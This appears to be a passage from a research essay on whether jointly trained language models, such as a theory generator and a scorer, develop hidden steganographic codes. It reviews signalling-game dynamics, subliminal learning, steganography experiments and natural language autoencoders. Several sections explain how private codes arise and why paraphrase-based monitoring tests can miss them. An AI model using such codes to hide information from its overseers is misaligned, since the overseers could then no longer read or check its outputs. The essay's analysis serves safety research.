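The imperfection they mention also affects the tie at β = 1. In the example with three independent leftovers, suppose the sampler gets each part of its code right 90% of the time, but the scorer relies on it as if it were right 99% of the time. This mismatch lowers the score by about 0.2 bits per seedling, so the coded pair scores −3.6 and the plain pair scores −3. The plain pair avoids the loss because its two networks ignore the wording and have no code to coordinate. With a strong scorer and the exact Bayesian weight, the objective therefore slightly favours plain theories whenever the code is imperfect, though a perfectly coordinated code would still tie.

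Two small experiments at β = 1 show how much the decoder affects the amount of information in the code. Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden variable with two values, so that an ideal code would hold about 0.72 bits of information about each observation. They trained an autoencoder with very flexible networks, which reproduced the distribution of the data almost exactly, but its code held only 0.0003 bits. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result. Hoffman and Johnson trained a basic autoencoder, with a weaker decoder, on images of handwritten digits. (Decoders in such models usually predict each pixel separately given the code, as Chen and colleagues point out.) Its code of ten numbers held about 15.6 bits, close to the 15.9 needed to identify one image among the 60,000 in the training set.

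The two experiments suggest that the incentive in the formula is strong enough to determine what training produces. But neither involved language, and a list of ten numbers has no overt meaning that a code could depart from. The experiments measure the total information in the code without separating open from hidden information.

A scorer that predicts measurements can gain even more from a code. With only two outcomes, tall and short, no probability can exceed 1, so a code can never gain more than the bits the scorer was missing. If the notebook records heights in centimetres, the scorer gives a probability density, which has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that the objective can rise without limit at β = 1, for a training set of two numbers, −1 and 1, and a decoder that can only predict a bell curve around a single value. The code identifies the number, and the decoder keeps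 narrowing its curve around it, while the encoder moves infinitely far from the true posterior. Setting a minimum width for the curve would cap the gain, and the precision of the grower's ruler provides a natural minimum.

Making the scorer as strong as possible would reduce the benefit of a hidden code, but by the same formula it would also reduce the benefit of openly stated information. A scorer that could model everything about seedlings by itself would gain nothing from being told that red light makes them taller, and the sampler could write empty theories without penalty. The scorer's limits make both readable theories and hidden codes useful to the pair.

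Any scorer for real scientific data will have such limits. Bengio and colleagues describe the inference network in their design as under constant pressure because it has too little compute. A language model that writes out the results from left to right would easily detect that seedlings 3, 8 and 11 always agree. It would be less likely to detect a regularity that links thousands of measurements across several notebooks, and a code could supply that missing information.

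### Swapping the meanings of texts

Suppose two texts have the same prior probability, such as "Red light makes seedlings taller" and "White light makes seedlings taller." If the sampler swaps them everywhere and the scorer treats each text as it used to treat the other, every data set keeps exactly the same score. This holds for every β and every scorer.

In symbols, let π be any rearrangement of the texts that preserves the prior, so that *P(π(T)) = P(T)*, and define the new networks by

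$$q'(\pi(T) \mid D) = q(T \mid D), \qquad s'(D \mid \pi(T)) = s(D \mid T)$$

The objective is a sum over texts in which each text contributes only through its prior, the sampler's probability for it and the scorer's estimate given it. The rearrangement changes which text each contribution belongs to and leaves the sum alone. The eight wordings of the red-light theory can stand for the eight patterns of leftovers in 40,320 different ways, and all of them score the same. (How a pair of networks might settle on one of them is a question about training rather than about the objective.)

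The objective therefore can't determine what words mean. It contains the data, the prior probability of each text and the two networks' agreement about what each text stands for, but nothing that ties "red" to red lamps. Chen and colleagues say that learning codes is "ill-posed" without further assumptions, because many models fit the data equally well. When Alemi and colleagues forced their autoencoder to put the right amount of information in its code, it recovered the true hidden variable, but only up to a relabelling. The same applies to text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires readable explanations. They rely on the starting point and a KL penalty to keep the explanations readable.

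Scientist AI's training has a single correct answer when the scorer is fixed, but not when the scorer is trained together with the theory generator, because every rearrangement of a solution is then another solution.

A prior based on ordinary language partly anchors texts to their usual meanings, because texts with different meanings often have different probabilities. Suppose people write "red light makes seedlings taller" twice as often as the same sentence about white light, and red light really does work better in two thirds of the trays. If the networks swapped the meanings of the two sentences, they would write the rarer one too often, which would add a penalty of a third of a bit per theory at β = 1. Swapping a sensible sentence with an absurd one would add a much larger penalty. But the anchoring depends entirely on how often people write each statement, so it is weakest for equally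 common statements with opposite meanings, which are plentiful in science.

The symmetry also requires that training can change both networks. A scorer with frozen weights can't learn a swap of "red" and "white". If the scorer must also predict ordinary human writing, the swap will make those predictions worse, unless the scorer can distinguish the sampler's theories from other text.

### Does the prior penalise hidden content?

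An argument in Section 3.7.6 of the 2025 Scientist AI proposal seems to rule out hidden encodings. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less probable, and elaborate hidden content would need many more bits.

Bengio and colleagues made this argument about a different danger, that a theory which explains the data might also contain a hidden agenda, meaning directives or goals that could turn the system into an agent. The argument is strong against that danger. Instructions for taking over a greenhouse don't help predict how tall its seedlings will grow, so they bring no gain in likelihood to offset the factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues add that planning a takeover would use computation the network needs for its predictions, which would also lower the likelihood. They conclude that hidden agendas seem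 difficult to embed, "although more research is needed to understand this threat model."

Unlike a hidden agenda, a hidden encoding carries information about the data. Ten bits of it can raise the likelihood by a factor of up to 1,024. At β = 1, the maximum gain exactly cancels the penalty. At β = 0.5, the penalty is only five bits, so the objective can reward the encoding. A code can also save a limited scorer computation, whereas a hidden agenda uses it up, so the proposal's second reason works in favor of hidden encodings.

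The argument also assumes that hidden content makes a theory longer, which isn't always true. The needlessly precise constant and the remark about the greenhouse door do add digits and words, which the prior counts. But "young plants" and "seedlings" can stand for different results even in a language where they are equally long and equally common. The eight wordings in the example all have the same length and the same prior. The information is in which one the sampler chose, and a prior that scores one text at a time gives that wording the same probability whether it was chosen as a code or at random.

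The length penalty can even favour a code over an open statement. This happens with β = 1 in the trays where the three leftover seedlings always agree and the scorer can't represent the connection. The sampler could openly add "except for 3, 8 and 11, where it is the other way round" whenever the three go against the theory. The scorer would then predict every seedling correctly, just as it does with the code. But the exception adds about ten bits to the penalty in half of the trays, or five bits per tray on average.

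| What the sampler does | Log-likelihood | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals the leftovers through its wording | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Doesn't mention the leftovers | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| States the exceptions openly | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Both the code and the open statement give the scorer the information it lacks. The open statement scores four bits worse because English needs several words to express what the sampler and scorer can encode in a choice between synonyms. The sampler could shorten the open statement by using a new, compact phrase for this particular exception, but if only the scorer could interpret it, the phrase would also be a code.

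## How easily would a private code get started?

A hidden encoding is rewarded only once the scorer can read it, which the scorer can't learn to do until the sampler starts writing it. Joint training lets the two networks develop a code gradually. A slight bias in the sampler's word choice gives the scorer something to learn, and the scorer's new estimates then change what the sampler learns. If both networks had to find the same code at once, codes might never appear, even where the objective rewards them.

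### How a slight tilt grows

Suppose the red-light theory leaves one seedling in each tray unexplained, and that seedling grows tall in half of the trays. The sampler can choose between two wordings with the same prior probability, "Red light makes seedlings taller" and "Seedlings grow taller under red light." It happens to use the first in 55% of its theories about trays where the unexplained seedling is tall, and in 45% of its theories about trays where it is short.

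The scorer learns from these theories to give the leftover a 55% chance of being tall after the first wording and a 45% chance after the second. If the leftover is tall, the first wording now scores log₂(0.55/0.45), or 0.29 bits, more than the second, and if it is short, 0.29 bits less.

The sampler then adapts to the new scores. As before, the best sampler raises the likelihood to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the first wording's share of the theories about tall leftovers should be 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45), so the tilt stays at 55%. At β = 0.5, the share should be 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. Once the sampler reaches that share, the scorer learns that the first wording means a 60% chance of a tall leftover, and the sampler's target rises to 69%.

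Write *pₙ* for the first wording's share after *n* such rounds. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}$$

so at β = 0.5 the logarithm of the odds doubles every round.

| Setting | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| β = 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
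| β = 0.5 | 55% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 83.3% | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| β = 1, limited scorer | 55% | 64.6% | 85.9% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the limited scorer from the earlier example, which treats three linked leftovers as independent. The first wording then gains 0.29 bits for each of the three, and the log odds triple every round even with the exact Bayesian weight. With both effects combined, the log odds are multiplied by 3/β each round, so the code grows for any β below 3, the same threshold as before.

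GFlowNet-EM comes close to letting each network finish adapting before the other one moves, but most joint training updates both networks in small steps, which spreads the same growth over many updates. The size of the first tilt has little effect on the number of rounds needed. At β = 0.5, a tilt of 55% passes 99% after five rounds, and a tilt of 51% after seven.

Chance alone can produce the tilt. If the sampler picks its wording at random for a hundred trays of each kind, the two shares will differ by ten points or more about one time in six. A pretrained network will also probably start with some tilt, because anything in its input can influence its phrasing. At β = 1, random variation in training can push the tilt either way, and only the small penalty for a code that the two networks use inconsistently pulls it back.

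### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis described a similar process in his 1969 book *Convention*. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both get a reward if the action suits the state. With two states and two signals, two conventions work perfectly, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The codes for the eight wordings were arbitrary in the same way.

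The players don't need to agree on anything beforehand, or to represent a convention or even each other. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a common model of how they learn. Every option starts with a weight of one, a player picks options in proportion to their weights, and a reward adds to the weight of whatever the player just did. Suppose the sender sees a tall leftover and happens to pick the first wording, and the receiver happens to guess "tall." If the reward adds one to the weight of each choice, the sender will pick that wording for the next tall leftover with probability two thirds, and the receiver will respond to it with "tall" with the same probability.

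Signalling games also have equilibria in which the signal means nothing. The sender uses the same signal in every state, the receiver ignores it, and neither can gain by changing alone. Plain use of the two wordings is an equilibrium of this kind. It lasts only if small departures from it die out, and in the table they do so only at β = 2.

Lewis's game leaves out two things that matter for theories. The sampler is penalized for departing from the prior, and the English words it uses already have meanings.

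### What reaches the sampler

How fast a tilt toward certain wording grows depends on how the sampler learns which wording scores well. It can learn from scores alone, from gradients passed back through the text, or through weights it shares with the scorer.

If the pair has only a shared reward, the sampler writes a theory and gets back a single number, as in ordinary reinforcement learning or with the GFlowNet loss. The number covers the whole text, so it doesn't show which word helped or how other wordings would have scored. Finding the 0.29-bit advantage therefore requires sampling both wordings many times and comparing the results.

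Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how hard it can be to start a code. They gave groups of neural networks puzzles that could be solved only by inventing a way to communicate. In one puzzle with three participants, networks that learned from reward alone found an optimal strategy within 5,000 attempts. With four participants and separate weights, they did no better than networks that couldn't communicate. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message earns no reward if the receiver misreads it, which discourages the sender from trying it again.

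A private code can start more easily between a sampler and a scorer than between those networks. Their senders and receivers both learned only from reward, but a scorer learns through ordinary gradients from the actual results for every tray. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for such experiments, calls the combination of a gradient-trained receiver and a reward-trained sender a "hybrid" approach. In preliminary runs for *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), a combination of this sort converged faster and more stably than the alternatives.

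Gradients through the text give the sampler far more information. A text is made of whole words, so a tiny change in the sampler's weights usually leaves the text and its score unchanged, which gives training no useful gradient. A continuous relaxation solves this by treating each word during training as a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary. The gradient then gives, for each position, how the score would change if the blend contained slightly more of any given word.

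*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) compared this method with learning from reward. A sender described an image in a made-up language, and a receiver had to pick that image out of 128. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and messages of up to 14 words, the gradient for one message could contain 140,000 numbers, whereas the reward is a single number. Havrylov and Titov passed discrete words to the receiver and used the blend only to calculate the gradient, because a sender can pack much more information into a blend than into words. Learning from reward usually needed about five times as many updates, although it did slightly better when messages were one word long. The receiver learned from gradients under both methods, so this comparison fits a sampler and scorer better than Foerster and colleagues' does. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023),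 a review of the field, cites seven papers in which relaxation outperformed learning from reward.

In the seedling example, a sampler that gets gradients could learn from a single theory in the second wording that the first wording would have scored higher. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes such feedback as "richer and dense." Gradients also reduce the dependence on chance. In a simple game that Foerster and colleagues analyse, every message earns the same average reward until the receiver has learned to use it, so the sender can't learn from reward which message to send, but the gradients don't cancel out in the same way.

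If the sampler and scorer share weights, any update that teaches the scorer that the first wording goes with tall leftovers also changes the sampler, even if the sampler still gets only one number per theory. Foerster and colleagues found that sharing weights sped up learning with both rewards and gradients, and was crucial for the best results in their games with handwritten digits. They attribute this to the difficulty separate networks have in arriving at the same protocol independently.

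Their networks, though, all had the same job of both sending and receiving. Predicting a tall seedling from a wording is the reverse of choosing a wording on seeing a tall seedling, and a network that learns one doesn't necessarily learn the other. Shared weights should therefore make a code develop faster, but we can't tell from these games how much faster.

### Networks with a common starting point

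The generator and scorer may have separate weights but still have started as copies of the same model. A developer might naturally fine-tune one copy of a language model to write theories and another to score them. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that such copies can pick up things from each other's text that other readers miss.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated that study's main experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student," a copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal.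 They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and was sometimes very large. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. For some animals, including the elephant and the dog, Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

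It matters a great deal whether the two models start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues' theory is that training on a teacher's output pushes a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a student can recover a preference from odd patterns in the teacher's number lists only if it shares the internal structures that produced them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's internal direction for a preference predicts its own number lists better than another model's.

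In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model had learned to count letters. Training on its text raised the accuracy of a student from the same base model by as much as 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different base model reached 9.5%, while its control reached 9.3%. Direct training took that second model to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which part of the shared history matters. It used small language models from the Pythia family, which come in versions with different initial weights and orderings of the training data. A run counted as a success if the student favoured the animal more than any control student did.

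| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was therefore weak but real. It was no longer consistently weaker than transfer between related models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that preserved only how often each number appeared. These lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, another model family. A student can thus learn from a tilt in frequencies alone, which is all the feedback loop needs at the start.

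Some researchers think the effect is too fragile to matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it comes from a training shortcut in which developers train a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. After tuning the learning rate separately for each size of add-on, they found that smaller add-ons transfer the preference more strongly, and that full training also transfers it when given far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without an add-on, so the artifact claim is probably wrong. Nief and colleagues' evidence on context has held up better. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when its instructions called it ChatGPT, as they had in training, and in 0.9% when they called it Qwen.

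Feng and colleagues also found that penalties meant to keep a student close to its original weights made it acquire the teacher's preference more strongly. This doesn't contradict the table above, because those penalties restrict the reader, whereas the prior weight β restricts the writer. But a developer shouldn't count on keeping the scorer close to its original weights to prevent it from learning a code.

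Subliminal learning isn't a hidden encoding, because the teacher's preference is the same in every list, whereas a code has to vary from tray to tray, and nothing in the experiments rewarded the teacher for passing the preference on. But the starting condition, a shared base model, does carry over. If a tall leftover affects the sampler's phrasing in a way no reader would notice, a scorer from the same base model is more likely than most to respond to it.

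### How learnable are hidden messages?

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) measured how much training a language model needs to hide information in its text. In a messaging task, the model had to hide given values in an innocent-looking answer to an unrelated question. In a hidden reasoning task, it had to calculate the values step by step while writing the answer, using the hidden text as its scratchpad.

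Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to send hidden messages almost perfectly in about a hundred steps, even though a second model lowered the reward for suspicious-looking text. Its hidden reasoning was still only 69% accurate after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%, and most of that success came from the first few values. Hidden reasoning failed with every hiding method that could work in any text.

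Supervised training on finished examples gave the same ordering. Messaging took between 300 and 2,100 steps to reach 95% accuracy. Hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as long where it succeeded, and in five of eleven combinations of model and task it never reached that accuracy within the training budget. The exception was a task whose answers contain many repetitive and arbitrary choices, where the model learned hidden reasoning under reinforcement learning in about twenty steps.

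Schulz and colleagues regard the difficulty of hidden reasoning as good news for people who monitor what models write, and it is. It is much less reassuring here, because a sampler only needs to send the scorer hidden messages. The sampler has the data as input, so it can detect that seedling 3 stayed short under a red lamp without any written reasoning, then encode that for the scorer. It would need hidden reasoning only if the useful information took many steps to calculate and it had nowhere else to do the calculation. If it could write an ordinary draft first, it could do the calculation there and encode only the result.

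The hundred steps shouldn't be taken as a forecast for joint training, however. The prompt described how to hide the message, and the reward reflected how many individual values were decoded correctly. In a variant, the model invented its own method and still learned to send messages quickly, but the copy that decoded the text was given a description of the method. A sampler and scorer would have no such description. But their code could start by carrying a fraction of a bit, and their decoder would keep adapting to whatever the sampler wrote.

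Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, come closer to a code without a description. They trained a small language model to solve problems by reasoning in writing, but penalised it for using the words it would normally need. In successful runs on a task about coin flips, the model adopted substitutes, and different runs settled on different ones, as expected in a Lewis signalling game. The model used these substitutes to solve the problems. When Skaf and colleagues put a fixed one at the start of the reasoning, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance.

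Skaf and colleagues argue that under reinforcement learning, a model can learn to write a code while learning to respond to it. They didn't measure the two separately, but the argument fits their set-up, in which the same network writes and reads, as it does in joint training with shared weights. The pressure was different, however, because they banned the plain words, whereas a sampler is free to use them and is penalized only for length and unusual phrasing.

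### What works against a code

Pretrained networks start with the ordinary meanings of words, and the feedback loop can strengthen those meanings too. Suppose that in 95% of cases, "red" initially goes with trays where red light really worked. At β = 0.5, the sampler's next target is 99.7%. For "red" to come to mean white, it would first have to become less informative to the scorer for a long period, and training would work against the change throughout. A full swap of meanings is therefore very unlikely to grow from a small tilt, even though the objective would score it just as highly once in place.

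Skaf and colleagues saw some of this pull towards existing meanings. On multiplication problems, their model replaced the banned terms with others that already meant the same thing. But the meanings of words don't settle the choice between two sentences that say the same thing, which is the choice that the 55% tilt exploits. A language prior can't do the job of pretrained meanings either. Havrylov and Titov added a penalty that made their sender's messages resemble English, and warned that "red" might still not refer to red. (The penalty did limit how much got through, since the receiver found the right image 52.5% of the time with it and 95.7% without it.)

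Noise in the reward is a second obstacle, mainly when training compares scores across different trays. If each of the other eleven seedlings in a tray follows the theory 80% of the time, chance alone makes the log-likelihood vary by about 2.7 bits from tray to tray. A sampler that compared scores across trays would need to try each wording on about 670 trays with tall leftovers before a difference of 0.29 bits stood out clearly. By then the scorer may have changed and the tilt may have reversed. But many training methods, including the one Schulz and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, compare several texts written for the same input. The other eleven seedlings then add the same amount to every score, so their noise cancels.

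The sampler can also convey the information in plain English instead of a code. If the leftover seedlings are tall because they stand near a window, "Seedlings by the window grow taller" adds only a few words, and a pretrained scorer can use it immediately. A code would need many rounds to become as useful. Once that sentence is included, it also removes much of the reward for developing a code. If it lets the scorer predict the leftover correctly 90% of the time, the most a code can still gain falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

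This works only for patterns that fit in a short sentence. An arbitrary list of exceptions doesn't fit, and a regularity that runs through several notebooks may not either. A code would help most with these, which are left over after the sampler has stated everything that is easy to state.

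## What happened when language models were trained to write and read explanations together?

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, is probably the closest large experiment to a jointly trained sampler and scorer. One language model writes a description of an activation, which is the list of several thousand numbers that a language model computes at one of its layers for each word it processes. A second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and both models learn at the same time. The researchers wanted people to be able to read what activations represent, and they also tested whether the descriptions carried information that a person would miss.

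### How the two models learn

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system built from three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbaliser receives an activation in its prompt, in place of a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads those passages and outputs a list of numbers. The verbaliser corresponds to the sampler, the reconstructor to the scorer, and the activation to the data.

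Both models learn to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(z \mid h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where *h* is the activation, *V(z | h)* is the probability that the verbaliser writes the text *z*, and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's attempt to recover *h*. If a scorer predicted a bell curve of fixed width around *R(z)*, the log-likelihood it gave to *h* would fall in proportion to this squared distance. The loss thus does the work of the log-likelihood term in the objective *J*.

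In each training step, the verbaliser writes descriptions for a batch of activations, and then both models update simultaneously. The reconstructor learns to predict the true activations from the descriptions through ordinary supervised training. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for lower reconstruction error. For the open models, training compares several descriptions of the same activation and favours the better ones.

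Within each step, the verbaliser's reward treats the reconstructor as fixed, and no gradient passes from one model to the other. Unlike a frozen scorer, the reconstructor then learns from the verbaliser's latest descriptions, so the next step's rewards reflect any link it has learned between wording and activations. The feedback loop that turned a 55% tilt into a code can therefore happen here too, over hundreds of small steps. The two models also start from the same weights, the condition under which subliminal learning was strongest.

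Training was unstable when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the target model. The verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. They therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

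According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a KL penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the way it wrote after the warm start. The penalty in *J* instead measures how far the sampler departs from a prior that doesn't depend on the data. The warm-started verbaliser presumably receives the activation, so the KL penalty doesn't discourage it from conveying whatever it already conveyed, including anything conveyed by accident through its word choice. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a very similar, independently developed system whose penalty is closer to the one in *J*. That penalty compares the decoder (Chalnev's verbaliser) with the original language model, which doesn't receive the activation.

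It's hard to say how strong these penalties are in Bayesian terms. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained new pairs on the open model Qwen3-8B with a penalty weight of 0.01. This doesn't mean β = 0.01, because converting squared error to a log-likelihood requires choosing the width of the bell curve, and their training method also rescales the rewards. So we can't tell from the weight alone whether the objective rewarded hidden information.

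### Better reconstruction, in mostly plain words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always guesses the average activation scores 0, and one that recovers every activation exactly scores 1. The pair usually scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start. Joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for autoencoders trained on three Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount to the score. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen processors.

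The pair could have improved by describing activations better or by developing a code. Several results show that models outside the pair could use at least part of the improvement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had other models answer questions from the descriptions alone, and the answers improved during training on all five tests, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one). Bazzani and Mossing asked an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a writer, such as their native language. It nearly always did better with descriptions of activations than with the writer's own text.

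The released verbalisers also work on models they weren't trained for. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied them to versions of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The verbalisers' descriptions named the secret word in plain English at 14 to 27% of positions. On the same prompts, they named a different version's secret word at no more than 2.8% of positions.

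None of this rules out a code that runs alongside the plain meaning.

### What rewording costs

To look for a hidden encoding, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the reconstructor reworded descriptions with the same meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the order of the passages and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

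The French result is the most informative because translation removes any code that depends on the choice of English synonyms or sentence patterns. If such a code had produced most of the rise from about 0.35 to about 0.7, translation would have undone most of that rise. The steady gap is also informative, since a self-reinforcing code should widen it.

Two other edits substantially damaged reconstruction, and the damage may have grown late in training. One condensed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both edits delete information, so a loss is expected. But the loss from the second edit means the reconstructor was using information from claims that a person couldn't accept as true all at once.

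In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) predicted that the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B would have a private dialect, then tested the pair. A model not involved in their training rewrote descriptions from 60 conversations. The median rewrite did 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of a different activation. Shuffling the words did 15.2% as much. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares concerns word order, but shuffling also destroys much of the words' ordinary meaning, so the result isn't good evidence of a convention.

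Although the median damage was small, about 5% of the rewrites did more than a quarter of the damage of a wrong description, even though a judge model had rated them as keeping the meaning. Denamganaï found no way to recognise these rewrites by reading them. Paraphrases from the outside model also did somewhat more damage than replacement words drawn from the verbaliser's own alternatives, when both changed the same amount of text. This suggests that the reconstructor works slightly better with the verbaliser's own vocabulary. The outside model was itself a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so its rewrites could have preserved conventions that all versions of that model share. The study is a draft and covers one trained pair, but it agrees with Anthropic's result that rewording usually does little damage.

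### Signs of drift

The clearest sign of a code comes from early runs without the warm start. In some of them, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. The reconstructor was extracting more information from text with little overt meaning, which satisfies both parts of the definition of a hidden encoding. These runs show that joint training can produce a private code between language models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no figures for them, so we don't know how common they were or how well they reconstructed.

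The warm start delayed or prevented this outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimisation their training would probably end in steganography. They haven't seen this in the runs they report, but writing quality fell steadily throughout training. This may be partly because the reward used the logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was much better at the same level of reconstruction.

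Bazzani and Mossing found another kind of drift. During the first 100 updates, scores rose on every test of what the descriptions revealed. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to the reconstructor was displacing information useful to an auditor. They didn't test whether rewording the descriptions harmed reconstruction, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the newer information was hidden.

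The verbaliser can also quote the text that the target model was reading. This works because the reconstructor began as a copy of the target, so the same words put it into a similar internal state. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's variants, which was given twelve neighbouring activations, the descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the original text, and no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. A person can read the quotation but can't work out what the model computed from it. Whether that counts as a hidden encoding depends on the choice of outside reader, since an untrained copy of the target model could work out much of it.

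### False statements that help the reconstructor

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. For example, when the text was about the records of a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser might name a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of such errors was substantial in the Claude runs and stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, on three open models, an index of invented content rose with the variance explained (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). The paper does not establish whether better reconstruction necessarily increases invention.

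Some of these false statements seem to give the reconstructor useful information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction the most. Deleting false claims that were related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy.

In an example from Chalnev, the original text says that Alice gives apples to Bob, but the decoder wrote about a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. If the encoder, Chalnev's counterpart to the reconstructor, uses only the fact that a girl is giving away countable objects, there is no hidden encoding, because a human reader can learn that from the sentence too. The sentence will mislead a person who believes the details, but Anthropic advises people to read descriptions for their themes, which means discounting the details as the encoder would.

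The false details would have been a hidden encoding if they had become symbols, much like "vigorous" coming to mean "in the back row." If the pair had consistently used "marbles" for apples and "coins" for pears, for example, the reconstructor would have recovered the apples from a sentence that doesn't mention them. The steganographic gap could detect such an encoding, but *I(D; T | m(T))* could not, as with the swap of "red" and "white."

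Rewording wouldn't reveal such a code. A faithful paraphrase would still mention the marbles, and a French translation would call them *billes*, which a multilingual reconstructor can read just as easily. Rewording would also miss any other code that depends on which claims a description makes rather than how it words them. To find one, a tester would have to change the claim itself, for instance by replacing the marbles with another equally wrong object.

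Denamganaï ran a similar experiment. An outside model altered a single claim in a description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright," and left nearly all the other words alone. The results below are average increases in the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation.

| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
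| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description of a different activation | 23.86° |

If single details worked as symbols in a hidden code, changing one should have moved the reconstruction far from its target. The reconstruction barely moved, so most invented details probably don't disrupt the pair's communication or carry hidden information. But the experiment changed claims that Denamganaï assumed to be true, not the invented ones, and it could have missed a code spread over several details.

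The table, though, gives people little reason to trust individual details in the descriptions. Making a claim false worsened reconstruction only about a thirtieth as much as accurately paraphrasing the description. The original description gave a better reconstruction than the altered version in only 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and the uncertainty range included chance. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the verbaliser to get any single detail right. Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results similarly. They think reconstruction rewards a description for identifying the activation, and that true claims do better only because they tend to lie closer to it.

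Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy, with another language model as the judge. When they applied it throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Applying it only for a short final phase improved accuracy with a much smaller loss of detail.

### From one activation to a theory

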